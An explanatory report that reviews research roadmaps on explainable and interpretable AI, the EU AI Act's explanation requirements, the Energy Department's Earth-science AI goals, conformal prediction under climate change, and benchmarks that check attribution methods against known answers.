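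A model rated *d* points above another should win on a share 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of datasets. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The differences in error are less dramatic, particularly between the EBM and LightGBM. A hospital might accept a slightly higher error than LightGBM's in return for a model its doctors can check, but it would give up much more accuracy by choosing the EBM over Kumo-Tabular.

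Most of this gap opened after the 2024 deadline. In June 2025 LightGBM was third in *TabArena*'s main table with 1,532 points, and the leader had 1,569. By October 2026 two dozen entries were ahead of LightGBM, and in November the leading model had 1,998 points, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable because the competitors change, but LightGBM's drop in the ranking shows that opaque models have improved quickly. The heart-attack study doesn't reflect this improvement because it used two early foundation models, which scored far below the 2026 leaders on TabArena.

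Results also depend on the choice of datasets. EBMs did worst on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. But in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a close relative of LightGBM, on a different collection of regression datasets. An opaque foundation model had chosen the pairs of columns that EBM used, which is a promising way to benefit from an opaque model without relying on its predictions. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) also built an additive model with pair terms. It finished in the top third among about 30 competitors on another large benchmark, and they report that the additive structure was an advantage when the test data differed from the training data.

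None of these rankings measures whether people understand the models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They had no objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model, so they used features such as tree size as stand-ins. EBMs were among the best methods for regression, but no method was consistently best for classification.

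A model's size matters because CRA's definition requires a person to predict the output *easily*. The EBM in the heart-attack study had 37 columns, so following one prediction means reading 37 curves as well as the pair tables. Someone could do this with patience and a calculator, but few could do it in their head. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) capped the number of parts in a model. The capped model came within 1.4 percentage points of opaque tree ensembles on a common accuracy score, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts. An EBM was slightly more accurate but had much larger tables to inspect. So even among interpretable models, the more accurate ones can be harder to follow.

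The 2024 milestone has been met. It required models to perform well but not to match the best opaque ones, and EBMs were close to the standard methods of the time. The target was also easy, because researchers had published the main ideas behind EBMs in 2012 and 2013. Bin Tareaf and colleagues note that such models have matched opaque ones on clinical data for a decade. Choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one for a difficult tabular dataset now probably means losing more accuracy than it did in 2024.

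### A legal requirement by 2029

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the requirement the researchers had in mind. It classes AI as high-risk mainly when it is put to certain listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits and policing, or when it is part of a product that already needs safety checks, such as a medical device or machinery. Aviation has its own rules, under which Europe's regulator is making explainability a condition of approval.

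Two of the Act's articles bear directly on explanation:

- **Article 13** applies to the developer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 86** applies to the organisation using the system. If a decision based on a listed high-risk use has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation. It must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

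Another transparency rule, Article 50, took effect in August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't help people understand the system's answers.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires an interpretable model. A bank could use an opaque credit model, document its error rates and tell a rejected applicant that the score counted heavily and that existing debts were the main reason. This explanation would be useful to the applicant and could satisfy the Act, but it could fail CRA's test because the applicant might still be unable to predict what the model would do if the debts were smaller.

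European data protection law may demand more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that such people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such a counterfactual explanation is close to CRA's definition.

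The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk, so in practice people will probably have to wait until the postponed date to use it.

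The 2029 milestone is therefore still open. If the new dates hold, a general duty to explain will apply in Europe about a year before the deadline. That duty would fall short of the milestone's "all", because the Act doesn't cover military systems, and a developer can avoid the high-risk category for some listed uses by showing that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but it has older rules for particular sectors, such as the duty of lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

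### Effective explanations by 2034

According to the 2034 milestone, which leaves "effectively" undefined, the algorithms will also help AI systems work in "open worlds", where they meet situations that were absent from their training. The same sentence appears in the 2034 milestone for uncertainty. It makes sense for an algorithm that detects its own faulty assumptions, but it is hard to see why explaining an action would have the same effect. The duplication suggests that the drafters gave the explanation milestone little thought.

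The goal for 2040 is clearer, namely that every AI system should explain both its reasoning about particular cases and its beliefs about the world, so that engineers and end users can trust it appropriately. CRA illustrates the difference with a system that predicts that a company in Orlando is not in coal mining, on the grounds that Florida has no mining companies. The system found this general rule in its data. An expert might accept it immediately, but another user would need to know where it came from. A list of the most influential inputs would show that "Orlando" mattered but would leave out the rule.

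The workshop on interaction produced a second set of explanation milestones, which the Computing Community Consortium published in the same roadmap. By 2024, AI systems would give concise, understandable explanations of their recommendations and actions. By 2029, they would compare alternatives by confidence and risk, and their explanations would measurably increase trust. By 2034, an untrained person would be able to understand a new system from its explanations.

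Today's chatbots only partly meet the 2024 milestone, by CRA's definition of an explanation. They will give a concise reason for almost any answer, but that reason can be plausible and still have little to do with how the chatbot reached the answer. Such a reason won't help anyone predict what the chatbot does next.

The 2029 target of higher trust conflicts with the other workshop's goal that users trust systems *appropriately*. A persuasive explanation of a bad system would increase trust and so count as progress toward the 2029 target. The drafters had reason to be careful, because the same chapter cites research showing that the length of an explanation alone can affect whether people believe an AI system.

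The interaction workshop also wanted users to be able to correct undesirable behaviour by 2024. Interpretable models make some corrections easy. In the heart-attack study, a single threshold for raising an alert caught 89 per cent of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75 per cent of the women. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0 by editing the EBM's curves and pair tables and adjusting its starting value for each sex. They could also see that sex influenced the score partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. But setting separate thresholds for men and women closed the gap about as well, and that also works on an opaque model. The study also doesn't show that users can make such corrections, because specialists made them.

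### Uncertainty and the origin of data

In 2019 the researchers wrote that there were essentially no methods for quantifying uncertainty under data shift or when the model itself was wrongly formulated. Their 2024 milestone was to estimate uncertainty in "basic cases" of data shift and to have a "good theoretical understanding" of the sources of error. The first part has been met, because methods for such cases now exist, including versions of conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of its stated ranges. There is no test for whether the second part has been met.

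The 2029 goal, estimates for *all* forms of data shift, is much harder. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used conformal prediction to give each person a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The sets included it for only 86 per cent of men and 82 per cent of people over 60. If a clinic with mostly older patients adopted the model, the sets would miss the right answer almost twice as often as the intended 10 per cent. Calibrating the method separately for each group fixed the problem, but developers can do that only for groups they think of in advance.

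The same study shows why data provenance belongs in a plan for trustworthy AI. Earlier models built from this survey had scored about 0.89. Two of their inputs were a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may result from a heart attack. A model that relies on them is partly recognising patients whom doctors have already treated. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models that remained. Knowing when and why someone recorded each input mattered far more than choosing between an interpretable model and an opaque one.

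The 2024 milestone for provenance was to have standards in at least two disciplines, such as medicines and electronic health records. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, includes a format for recording where information came from. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards for use across industries. These roughly meet the milestone. The 2029 milestone is adoption by most scientific fields, which is still far from being met. The AI Act may help, because Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to keep track of how they collected their data and where it came from.

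### The forecast about general capability

The roadmap's introduction predicts that after 20 years AI systems will still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". CRA defended academic research partly on this basis, arguing that companies had the data and computing power, but their applications would "bring limited innovations" unless universities answered fundamental questions.

One of the roadmap's milestones for 2034 is a system that can read a textbook, work through the exercises and prepare new teaching material. By the mid-2020s, about ten years early, companies had built ordinary chatbots that could do this. The researchers had also scheduled effective explanation for 2034, so people would have learned to understand AI systems at about the same time as the systems became broadly capable. Instead, the systems became capable first, and the explanation milestones now apply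 to systems that are much harder to explain than those the workshops discussed.

The milestones mostly suit specialised systems, such as a model that assesses loans from a table of applicants. A general-purpose chatbot takes ordinary language as its input and may be used for both recruitment and cookery, so neither "data with meaningful features" nor "high-risk application" describes it well. CRA called explaining deep neural networks an open research topic and mentioned efforts to visualise how they work, but set no milestone for understanding their internal parts.

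In March 2025, AAAI published another report on the future of the field, written by a panel led by its president at the time, Francesca Rossi. The panel covered 17 topics, including reasoning, trustworthiness, evaluation and artificial general intelligence, and surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report has no separate chapter on explanation. It describes research challenges for each topic but sets no dates for solving them, and it does not update the 2019 milestones.

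## The US Department of Energy's goals for Earth system science, 2022

The US Department of Energy funds 17 national laboratories, which simulate the Earth's climate on some of the world's largest supercomputers. Researchers at two of the department's workshops drew up plans for AI that scientists could understand. The first workshop, in 2018, covered science in general and set no dates. The second, in 2021, covered the Earth system and set goals for up to ten years ahead.

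### What the 2018 workshop asked for

The 2018 workshop covered scientific machine learning, the use of machine learning on scientific data and simulations. *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (Baker, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists six research priorities and describes three of them, including interpretability, as fundamental to every use of the technique. The U.S. Department of Energy's brochure about the workshop, *Scientific Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence*, presents the problem as balancing increasingly complex models with users' need to understand the results, which is much the same tension DARPA had started from.

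Baker and colleagues knew of DARPA's programme but thought scientists had an advantage over its teams because they already understood much about the systems they model. Moving air must conserve mass and energy, for example, while there is no comparable law for what a bicycle looks like in a photograph. Neural networks could already detect extreme weather accurately in climate simulations, but their design did not reflect the physics of fluid flow. Baker and colleagues expected that building in such physical constraints would make the networks more accurate and, almost certainly, easier to interpret.

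They wanted research on three problems. Scientists needed better ways to explore data with many variables. They also needed to break a trained model's decisions into steps a person can follow, such as steps that match known physical laws, and they needed measures of how two models differ. One standard measure, the Akaike information criterion, weighs how well a model fits the data against how many parameters it has. According to Baker and colleagues, such measures work for simple models but not for deep neural networks.

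### From white papers to published goals

Before the Earth science plan, the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) held four town hall meetings on AI in science, with over 1,300 scientists. In December 2020, a few months after the report on those meetings came out, a team from the national laboratories asked researchers for white papers of up to three pages on Earth system predictability, or how well scientists can predict the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and living things as one system. The papers had to address the water cycle and its extremes, such as floods and droughts. The call mentioned explainable AI as one way to learn from complex data.

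The team received 156 papers from 640 authors. About 100 researchers then designed a workshop with 17 sessions, nine on Earth science topics such as hydrology and eight on computing methods. The call had announced three workshops, but the organisers held only one, virtually, on ten days over five weeks between 25 October and 3 December 2021.

The session on explainable, interpretable and trustworthy AI lasted two hours on 30 November, according to the agenda that Argonne National Laboratory printed with the report. Another two-hour discussion on the final afternoon covered short-term, five-year and ten-year goals for all 17 topics. The session leaders wrote the chapters, and the report appeared in September 2022. Line Pouchard of Brookhaven National Laboratory chaired the explainability session and is the first of the eight researchers named on its chapter. Amy McGovern of the NSF's weather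 institute is also named. The chapter doesn't record how many participants supported each goal, so the goals are best read as the judgement of these eight people.

### Six grand challenges

The chapter begins with six "grand challenges", which explain what the goals are for:

1. **Discover forward models from data.** A forward model calculates effects from causes, as the laws of motion give a ball's path from its speed and direction. The eight researchers wanted AI to find such models for ecosystems, where nobody knows in advance which variables matter.
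2. **Make AI results reproducible and robust.** Other teams should be able to obtain the same result, and it should not depend on accidents of the data or training.
3. **Turn prediction intervals into confidence regions.** This would let scientists use an accurate black box to draw conclusions about nature as well as to forecast.
4. **Observe neglected places and serve the people there.** Many cities, for example, have air pollution sensors in some districts and few in others.
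5. **Develop a common language.** Earth scientists often don't know the jargon of AI.
6. **Build explanation methods around Earth science.** Researchers mostly borrow methods designed for other purposes and then have to adapt them.

The third challenge concerns the link between prediction intervals and confidence regions. A prediction interval is a range for something that scientists will later observe, such as tomorrow's river level. A confidence region is a range for a hidden property of the system, such as how fast the soil absorbs rain. Scientists can use prediction intervals to find a confidence region by trying different values of the hidden property and keeping those whose intervals contain the observed result. Suppose a model predicts a river level of 2.0 to 2.6 metres if the soil absorbs 5 millimetres of rain an hour, 1.6 to 2.2 metres at 10 millimetres, and 1.2 to 1.8 metres at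 15. If the river then reaches 2.1 metres, only the first two rates remain plausible.

This works because absorption is one of the model's inputs. An ordinary neural network trained on rainfall and river levels has no parameter that stands for absorption, so scientists can't try different values for it. The researchers hoped that networks could learn internal quantities with a physical meaning, which scientists could then vary in the same way.

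For the fourth challenge, the researchers proposed better sensors and models, followed by the "responsible" use of AI to create synthetic data for places with few measurements. This is risky because the places that most need synthetic data have the fewest real measurements to check it against. A model trained on well-monitored districts could wrongly estimate that a polluted district has clean air, and only new sensors there would reveal the error.

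### Three types of explanation

The chapter describes the explanation methods of the time as a "zoo". It separates models designed to be understandable from post hoc methods, which it sorts into three types. The right-hand column below shows what a forecaster might learn from each type after a neural network warns of a tornado.

| Type | Examples of methods | Possible explanation of the warning |
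|---|---|---|
| 1. Saliency maps and feature importance | Layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP, gradients | The network relied mainly on strong rotation in one part of the radar image |
| 2. Local approximations | LIME, partial dependence plots | In conditions like tonight's, a little more wind shear raises the estimated risk by 10 percentage points |
| 3. Indirect or heuristic explanations | Counterfactuals, similar examples | With drier air near the ground, the network would not have given a warning |

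The types differ in the form of the answer, not its reliability. All three statements could be true of the same network, and any could be false. The chapter classifies research on what groups of neurons do inside a network as Type 1, although this research tries to identify the network's internal parts rather than the inputs behind one output.

The researchers were sceptical of the existing methods. Most had been developed for data with a strong signal and little noise, and often for uses in which a mistake does little harm. Saliency maps in radiology had long been a favourite example of success until Arun and colleagues questioned their usefulness in 2021. The researchers also knew of no general way to find combined effects in a model, such as heavy rain, saturated soil and melting snow together causing a flood. Existing methods could do this only for special cases such as random forests.

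### The goals in four strands

The chapter divides its goals into four strands. The table condenses them and keeps the chapter's time periods, which leaves three cells empty.

| Strand | Near or short term | Five years | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Software that links models across scales, with explanations and guaranteed uncertainty ranges; explainable models of well-understood processes, with benchmarks | – | Guidelines on when to use or require explainable methods; a rigorous framework for judging explanations |
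| Robustness and reproducibility | Community standards for documenting models; benchmarks, metrics and testing software | – | Highly reproducible models that speed up discovery; automated training and testing; linked data facilities |
| Benchmarks and uncertainty | Standard definitions and metrics; uncertainty methods that suit Earth data; reliable benchmarks | – | Methods and hardware designed together; use on extreme events and forecasts for seasons to decades; tracking of uncertainty through chains of models |
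| Ethics | Community involvement from the start; first work on standards for sharing data and models | A publicly accepted definition of trustworthy, ethical and responsible AI; projects that follow accepted standards; continued work on explainable methods | Most AI methods explainable or interpretable; AI tools that help with decisions on climate resilience and justice |

The first explainability goal concerns models that work at different scales. One model might simulate chemical reactions in a few centimetres of soil and another the flow of water through a whole valley. The valley model depends on the soil model's results, but running the soil model everywhere would take too much computing power, so a fast AI model could stand in for it. The researchers thought that "all of the pieces" for such software already existed and suggested a few pilot projects.

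The second is to train models on processes scientists already understand, such as seasonal changes in water quality in a well-studied river basin, and compare the explanations with expert opinion. If the explanation methods recover what experts know, scientists would have more reason to use them where nobody knows the answer.

Reproducibility was a long-standing concern. Baker and colleagues had already cited a machine-learning group that spent nearly two months trying and failing to reproduce another group's findings. The 2022 chapter cites an experiment by Gundersen and colleagues in which common commercial platforms did not make even a simple digit-recognition result reproducible by default. According to the chapter, Earth scientists might never reproduce complex results to the last decimal place. It suggests using statistical comparisons instead, which climate modellers already use to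 check whether simulations on different computers behave the same overall. In 2022 nobody had yet applied those tests to AI models.

The chapter notes that machine learning had no rigorous definition of uncertainty quantification, and that developers had tested most methods on clean data of a single kind. Earth scientists, however, combine data from satellite images, sparse ground stations and simulations, which differ in accuracy and resolution. They also had no benchmarks to show where a method fails on such data. A common metric would be useful quickly because researchers could use it to compare existing methods.

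The ethics strand contains the only five-year goals and the only explicit ten-year goal for explainability, while the explainability strand has no goal with a specific year. The report's overall roadmap, as reproduced by E3SM, includes benchmark datasets, AI research centres and better predictions, but not explainability or trust.

### When the goals fall due

The chapter lists its goals under the heading "Short-term (<5 years), 5-year, and 10-year Goals", but three of the four strands have only short-term and long-term goals. The fourth, ethics, has goals for the "near term", "short term" and "long term". Its "short term" means five years ("within the five-year timeframe"), whereas in the heading it means less than five years.

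Other parts of the report group their goals differently. The executive summary, also published separately as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth System Predictability* (2022), refers to two-, five- and ten-year goals. Charuleka Varadharajan, one of the report's editors, used the same three periods in Askey and Core's (2023) announcement of the results, *New report details AI infrastructure for Earth system predictability*. The land-modelling chapter has separate short-, mid- and long-term goals, so the report's format did not require the explainability group to merge its own.

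The report also gives no start date. The clock could start when the workshop ended, in December 2021, or when the report appeared, in September 2022. Combining the earlier start with the shorter period, and the later start with the longer one, gives the following range:

| Label | Earliest due date | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|
| Near or short term | December 2023 | September 2027 |
| Five years | December 2026 | September 2027 |
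| Long term, if it means ten years | December 2031 | September 2032 |

The choice of start date makes a difference of only nine months, but the definition of "short term" matters much more. Depending on the definition, a short-term goal still unfinished in December 2026 could be three years late or have nine months left.

The researchers called some goals "long term" partly because they were difficult. They said they had put the easiest work first, but they wanted work on many of the long-term, ten-year goals to begin immediately, above all the framework for judging explanations.

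### Split conformal prediction

The short-term goal on linking models asks for uncertainty estimates with "finite sample guarantees", and suggests conformal prediction as a way to get them. Such a guarantee holds for a limited amount of data, not just in the ideal case of unlimited data. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, analysed for models that predict numbers. It works with any model:

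1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside *n* other cases, called the calibration set.
2. Use the model to predict each calibration case and record the size of its error, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90 per cent coverage, and use it to find the margin *q*.
5. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus *q*.

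The margin is

$$q=r_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where *r*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*th smallest calibration error and the brackets mean "round up". With 19 calibration errors and 90 per cent coverage, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 12 centimetres and a river model predicts a level of 240 centimetres, the range is 228 to 252 centimetres.

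The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's error with the 19 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The range contains the true value if that error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent. The formula uses *n* + 1 to count the new case as well. Using the 17th smallest of the original 19 errors, roughly 90 per cent of the way through, would give a probability of only 17/20, or 85 per cent.

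Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state that with *n* calibration cases, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) unless errors tie. With 500 calibration cases, a 90 per cent range therefore has a true coverage of 90.0 to 90.2 per cent. This holds even for a terrible model, but its large errors make the ranges too wide to be useful.

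The calibration set must have at least nine cases for 90 per cent coverage and at least 99 for 99 per cent. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and only an infinite range guarantees that coverage. This is a problem for the extreme floods and droughts that the workshop focused on, because a river may have only a few on record.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If half the days on a river are calm and half are stormy, a range that is right on 99 per cent of calm days and 81 per cent of stormy ones still has 90 per cent coverage, but someone who consults the forecast only before storms gets 81 per cent. More elaborate versions widen the range when the model is less certain, but, as *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) notes, no method can guarantee exact coverage for every situation from limited data without further assumptions.

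### Why a changing climate breaks the guarantee

The counting argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable, as with shuffled cards. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because summer follows spring and one hot day often follows another. Climate change also adds a trend, so when scientists calibrate a model on the past and use it for the future, the new cases all come from a warmer world. Their errors may then no longer be equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

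Suppose a temperature model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a margin of 2.5 °C covers 90 per cent of them. If warming later makes its predictions 1.5 °C too low on average, with the same spread, that margin covers only about 74 per cent, and this drop could not be detected from the calibration data.

Dependence between one day and the next is a less serious problem. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) sets out to explain why split conformal prediction has often been accurate on data that clearly aren't exchangeable. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method can still work under other assumptions, for instance in suitable models of a stationary series. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, which isn't true of a warming climate.

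In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, Mariya (2026) tested the method on global temperature forecasts from six hours to ten days ahead, using data from 2017 and 2018 for calibration and from 2019 to 2021 for testing. When each place had its own margin, average coverage was close to the intended 90 per cent and showed no clear drift over the three years. But the misses tended to fall on the same days, and the day-to-day variance in the share of places covered was about 3 to 10 times what it would be if each place missed independently. A national emergency agency would therefore face some days when many of its local forecast ranges fail at once.

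Three years is too short to test the effect of a long warming trend. Weather forecasters can check a ten-day forecast after ten days and widen later ranges if too many earlier ones missed the actual weather. Climate scientists cannot check a projection for 2060 until 2060, so they have to assume that a model's errors in today's climate indicate its errors in a warmer one. *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles* (2024) combines many climate models with observations to produce conformal ranges, but there are still no future observations to check those ranges against.

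Linking models can weaken these guarantees. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) applies conformal prediction to small-scale processes inside clouds, which larger atmospheric models need as components. If three linked components each have 90 per cent coverage, the chance that all three ranges are right could be as low as 70 per cent. Each component's coverage may also fall below 90 per cent once it is linked, because its inputs now come from another model rather than from the data used for calibration. The short-term goal of linked models with guarantees therefore depends on tracking uncertainty through a chain of models, which the same chapter lists as a long-term goal. Conformal prediction was a reasonable suggestion for a single model in a stable setting, but "all of the pieces" were not yet present for the Earth as a whole.

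### Explanations that can be proved wrong

The most ambitious explainability goal is a rigorous framework for judging explanations. Argonne National Laboratory's chapter says that researchers had no way to measure an explanation's value, so they couldn't show that a method was wrong or that one method was better than another. This also made it easy to find reasons afterwards to believe a misleading result.

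For example, a saliency map for a neural network that predicts tornadoes might highlight the rotating part of a storm, and a forecaster may say that the network has learned the right physics. If the map highlights a patch of rain instead, the forecaster may reason that heavy rain often accompanies the rotation. If forecasters can find a sensible explanation for any map, the maps can't provide evidence against the method.

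An explanation can be disproved only if it predicts something that might not happen. The claim "the network relied on the rotation" implies that removing the rotation from the image will change the warning more than removing something else. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong. This test is imperfect because a storm with a hole in it looks like nothing in the training data, and the network may react to the hole. Researchers have devised several such tests, and the chapter cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that tested eight saliency methods. The chapter's statement that "there are no methods" is therefore too strong, although no test was generally accepted in 2022.

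A framework would also have to separate whether an explanation describes the network correctly from whether the network describes nature correctly. The short-term goal on well-understood processes conflates the two. If a water-quality model had wrongly learned to rely on the date instead of the temperature, an accurate explanation would show this, but experts would mark it down because they know that temperature matters. A bad explanation method that always produced textbook answers would score well. Comparison with experts is a fair test of an explanation only when scientists know that the model has learned the right relationship, and they usually want an explanation because they don't know that.

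The researchers acknowledged that Earth scientists would need help from other sciences, including the social sciences, to build the framework. They also saw "plenty of debate" about what explanations are for. This may be the greater obstacle, because people must agree on the purpose of explanations before they can use a framework to judge which one is better. DARPA's managers had already concluded that different users need different explanations, so a single score could not serve everyone.

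Ten years is a reasonable period for such a problem, but other goals depend on solving it sooner. By year five, all AI researchers in the field were supposed to be following accepted standards for trustworthy AI. Without a test for explanations, those standards could require developers to provide an explanation but could not require it to be correct.

### Most methods explainable or interpretable

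The chapter's ten-year goal is for most AI methods to be explainable or interpretable. Progress is hard to measure because the chapter doesn't specify what to count or how many methods already qualified in 2022.

The share of AI that counts as interpretable depends on whether one counts published methods, methods in regular use or the forecasts they produce. If a weather service has six AI models simple enough to inspect and four large neural networks, most of its models are interpretable. But if the networks produce 95 per cent of its forecasts, the interpretable models produce only 5 per cent. A count of methods could therefore show success even though the public relies mostly on forecasts from black boxes.

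The ambiguity of "explainable" is a bigger problem. If any post hoc analysis is enough, nearly every method already qualified when the report appeared, because analysts could apply LIME or SHAP to almost any model. If the explanation has to be correct, researchers can't assess the goal until they have the framework for judging explanations, which is itself a long-term goal. Both goals could be due in the same year, leaving no time to apply the framework to the methods.

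Agreement on the meaning of "interpretable" would also be hard to reach in time. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that interpretability has become a common aim in the physical sciences but lacks a clear definition. A physicist may want a short equation that fits into existing theory. CRA's definition only requires that a person can predict the model's output, so a model could meet it without teaching a physicist anything new.

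The stated purpose of the Energy Department workshop's goal is to encourage "additional trust" and the ethical use of AI, whereas DARPA asked for appropriate trust in 2016. The goal would be better if it named the models that people use for consequential decisions, such as flood warnings, and required evidence that the explanations help users notice when those models are wrong.

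## What became of the Earth science goals

Since the Energy Department's workshop, researchers have made the most progress on goals they can score by computer, such as forecast accuracy, and the least on goals that required people to agree on a definition or standard. The biggest change in this period was the arrival of neural networks in daily weather forecasting, and methods for explaining AI contributed very little to it.

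### Explanations checked against a known answer

The workshop's chapter complained that nobody could show an explanation to be wrong. Three researchers at Colorado State University were already working on this by inventing problems whose correct explanation they knew in advance. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map shows how far 458 points in the oceans are above or below normal, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. From each map the researchers calculated an invented climate value:

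$$y=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the departure from normal at point *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is that point's own function, a line with several bends that passes through zero. Because the terms are added together, the true contribution of point *i* is *C<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*).

They trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000 it accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in *y*, compared with 65 per cent for a linear model, so it had learned something close to the true rules. They then measured the correlation between each explanation method's map and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

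*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes a second benchmark, which used a convolutional network, a type that scans images for local patterns. Each image contained outlines of circles and squares, and the network had to decide which shape covered more pixels. It was right for over 99 per cent of 50,000 test images. In the correct explanation, every circle pixel counts towards the answer "circles" and every square pixel counts against it.

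The scores for sea temperatures below are averages over all the test maps, and those for shapes are typical values from individual images.

| Method | Sea temperatures | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | About 0 | Not comparable |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, positive-only rule | Loses the sign | 0.1–0.2 |
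| Relevance propagation, combined rule | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

The gradient does badly on sea temperatures because it shows how *y* would respond to a little more warming at each point, rather than how much each point contributed to *y*. Suppose *y* rises by 3 for each degree of warming at a point that is 2 degrees colder than normal. The gradient is +3, but the point's contribution is 3 × −2 = −6. Since points are colder than normal about as often as they are warmer, the gradient has the opposite sign to the contribution about half the time, and a scientist who reads it as a map of causes will be misled.

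The positive-only rule gives every input the sign of the final prediction, so it can't show that some inputs had the opposite effect. In one test it marked the whole Atlantic as raising *y* when the Atlantic had lowered it.

In another experiment, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel in the shape images and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several popular methods then assigned no importance to the body of each shape, because they multiply by the input's value and the shapes' pixels were now zero. Converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius shifts the inputs in the same way, so a climate scientist could get a different explanation of the same forecast just by changing the units.

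The group also tried the methods on a more realistic problem, counting atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps. The network chose correctly between "none", "one" and "two or more" in 62 per cent of test cases. It was almost twice as deep as the shape network, and several methods produced explanation maps that were mostly noise. The other methods disagreed with each other, and nobody could tell which was right because the correct explanation was not known.

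A method that scores well on one network doesn't always score well on another. Three methods scored 0.8 on sea temperatures but only between 0.5 and 0.6 on shapes. Mamalakis and colleagues found no method that was best in every respect.

However, the "true" explanation describes the formula, not the network. Neighbouring sea temperatures rise and fall together, so a network could rely on one point instead of the next with hardly any loss of accuracy. An explanation that correctly showed this would score badly against the formula. Mamalakis and colleagues used a million maps to match the network to the formula as closely as they could, but they accept that some difference always remains. Their formula also leaves out combined effects, such as heavy rain falling on saturated soil, which the workshop's chapter had identified as a weakness of existing methods.

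*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) gives climate scientists a way to rank explanation methods when the correct explanation is unknown. The paper scores each method on several properties, including whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly and whether the inputs it highlights really affect the output. Methods that did well on some properties did worse on others, so a scientist still has to decide which properties matter for the task.

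The short-term goal of benchmarks for explainable models is partly met. The chapter proposed benchmarks based on well-understood natural processes, but the best-developed ones use artificial data. The long-term goal of a rigorous framework is not due until 2031 or 2032, but researchers can now at least eliminate some bad methods.

### Software and reproducible results

The chapter's first research priority for explanation was an easy-to-use software library. ICLR's *Explainable, Interpretable, and Trustworthy AI for the Earth Sciences*, the summary of a 2022 conference talk, mentions that Montgomery Flora and colleagues were preparing a standard toolkit for the Earth sciences. Flora has since released a free package, scikit-explain, so this priority has been met.

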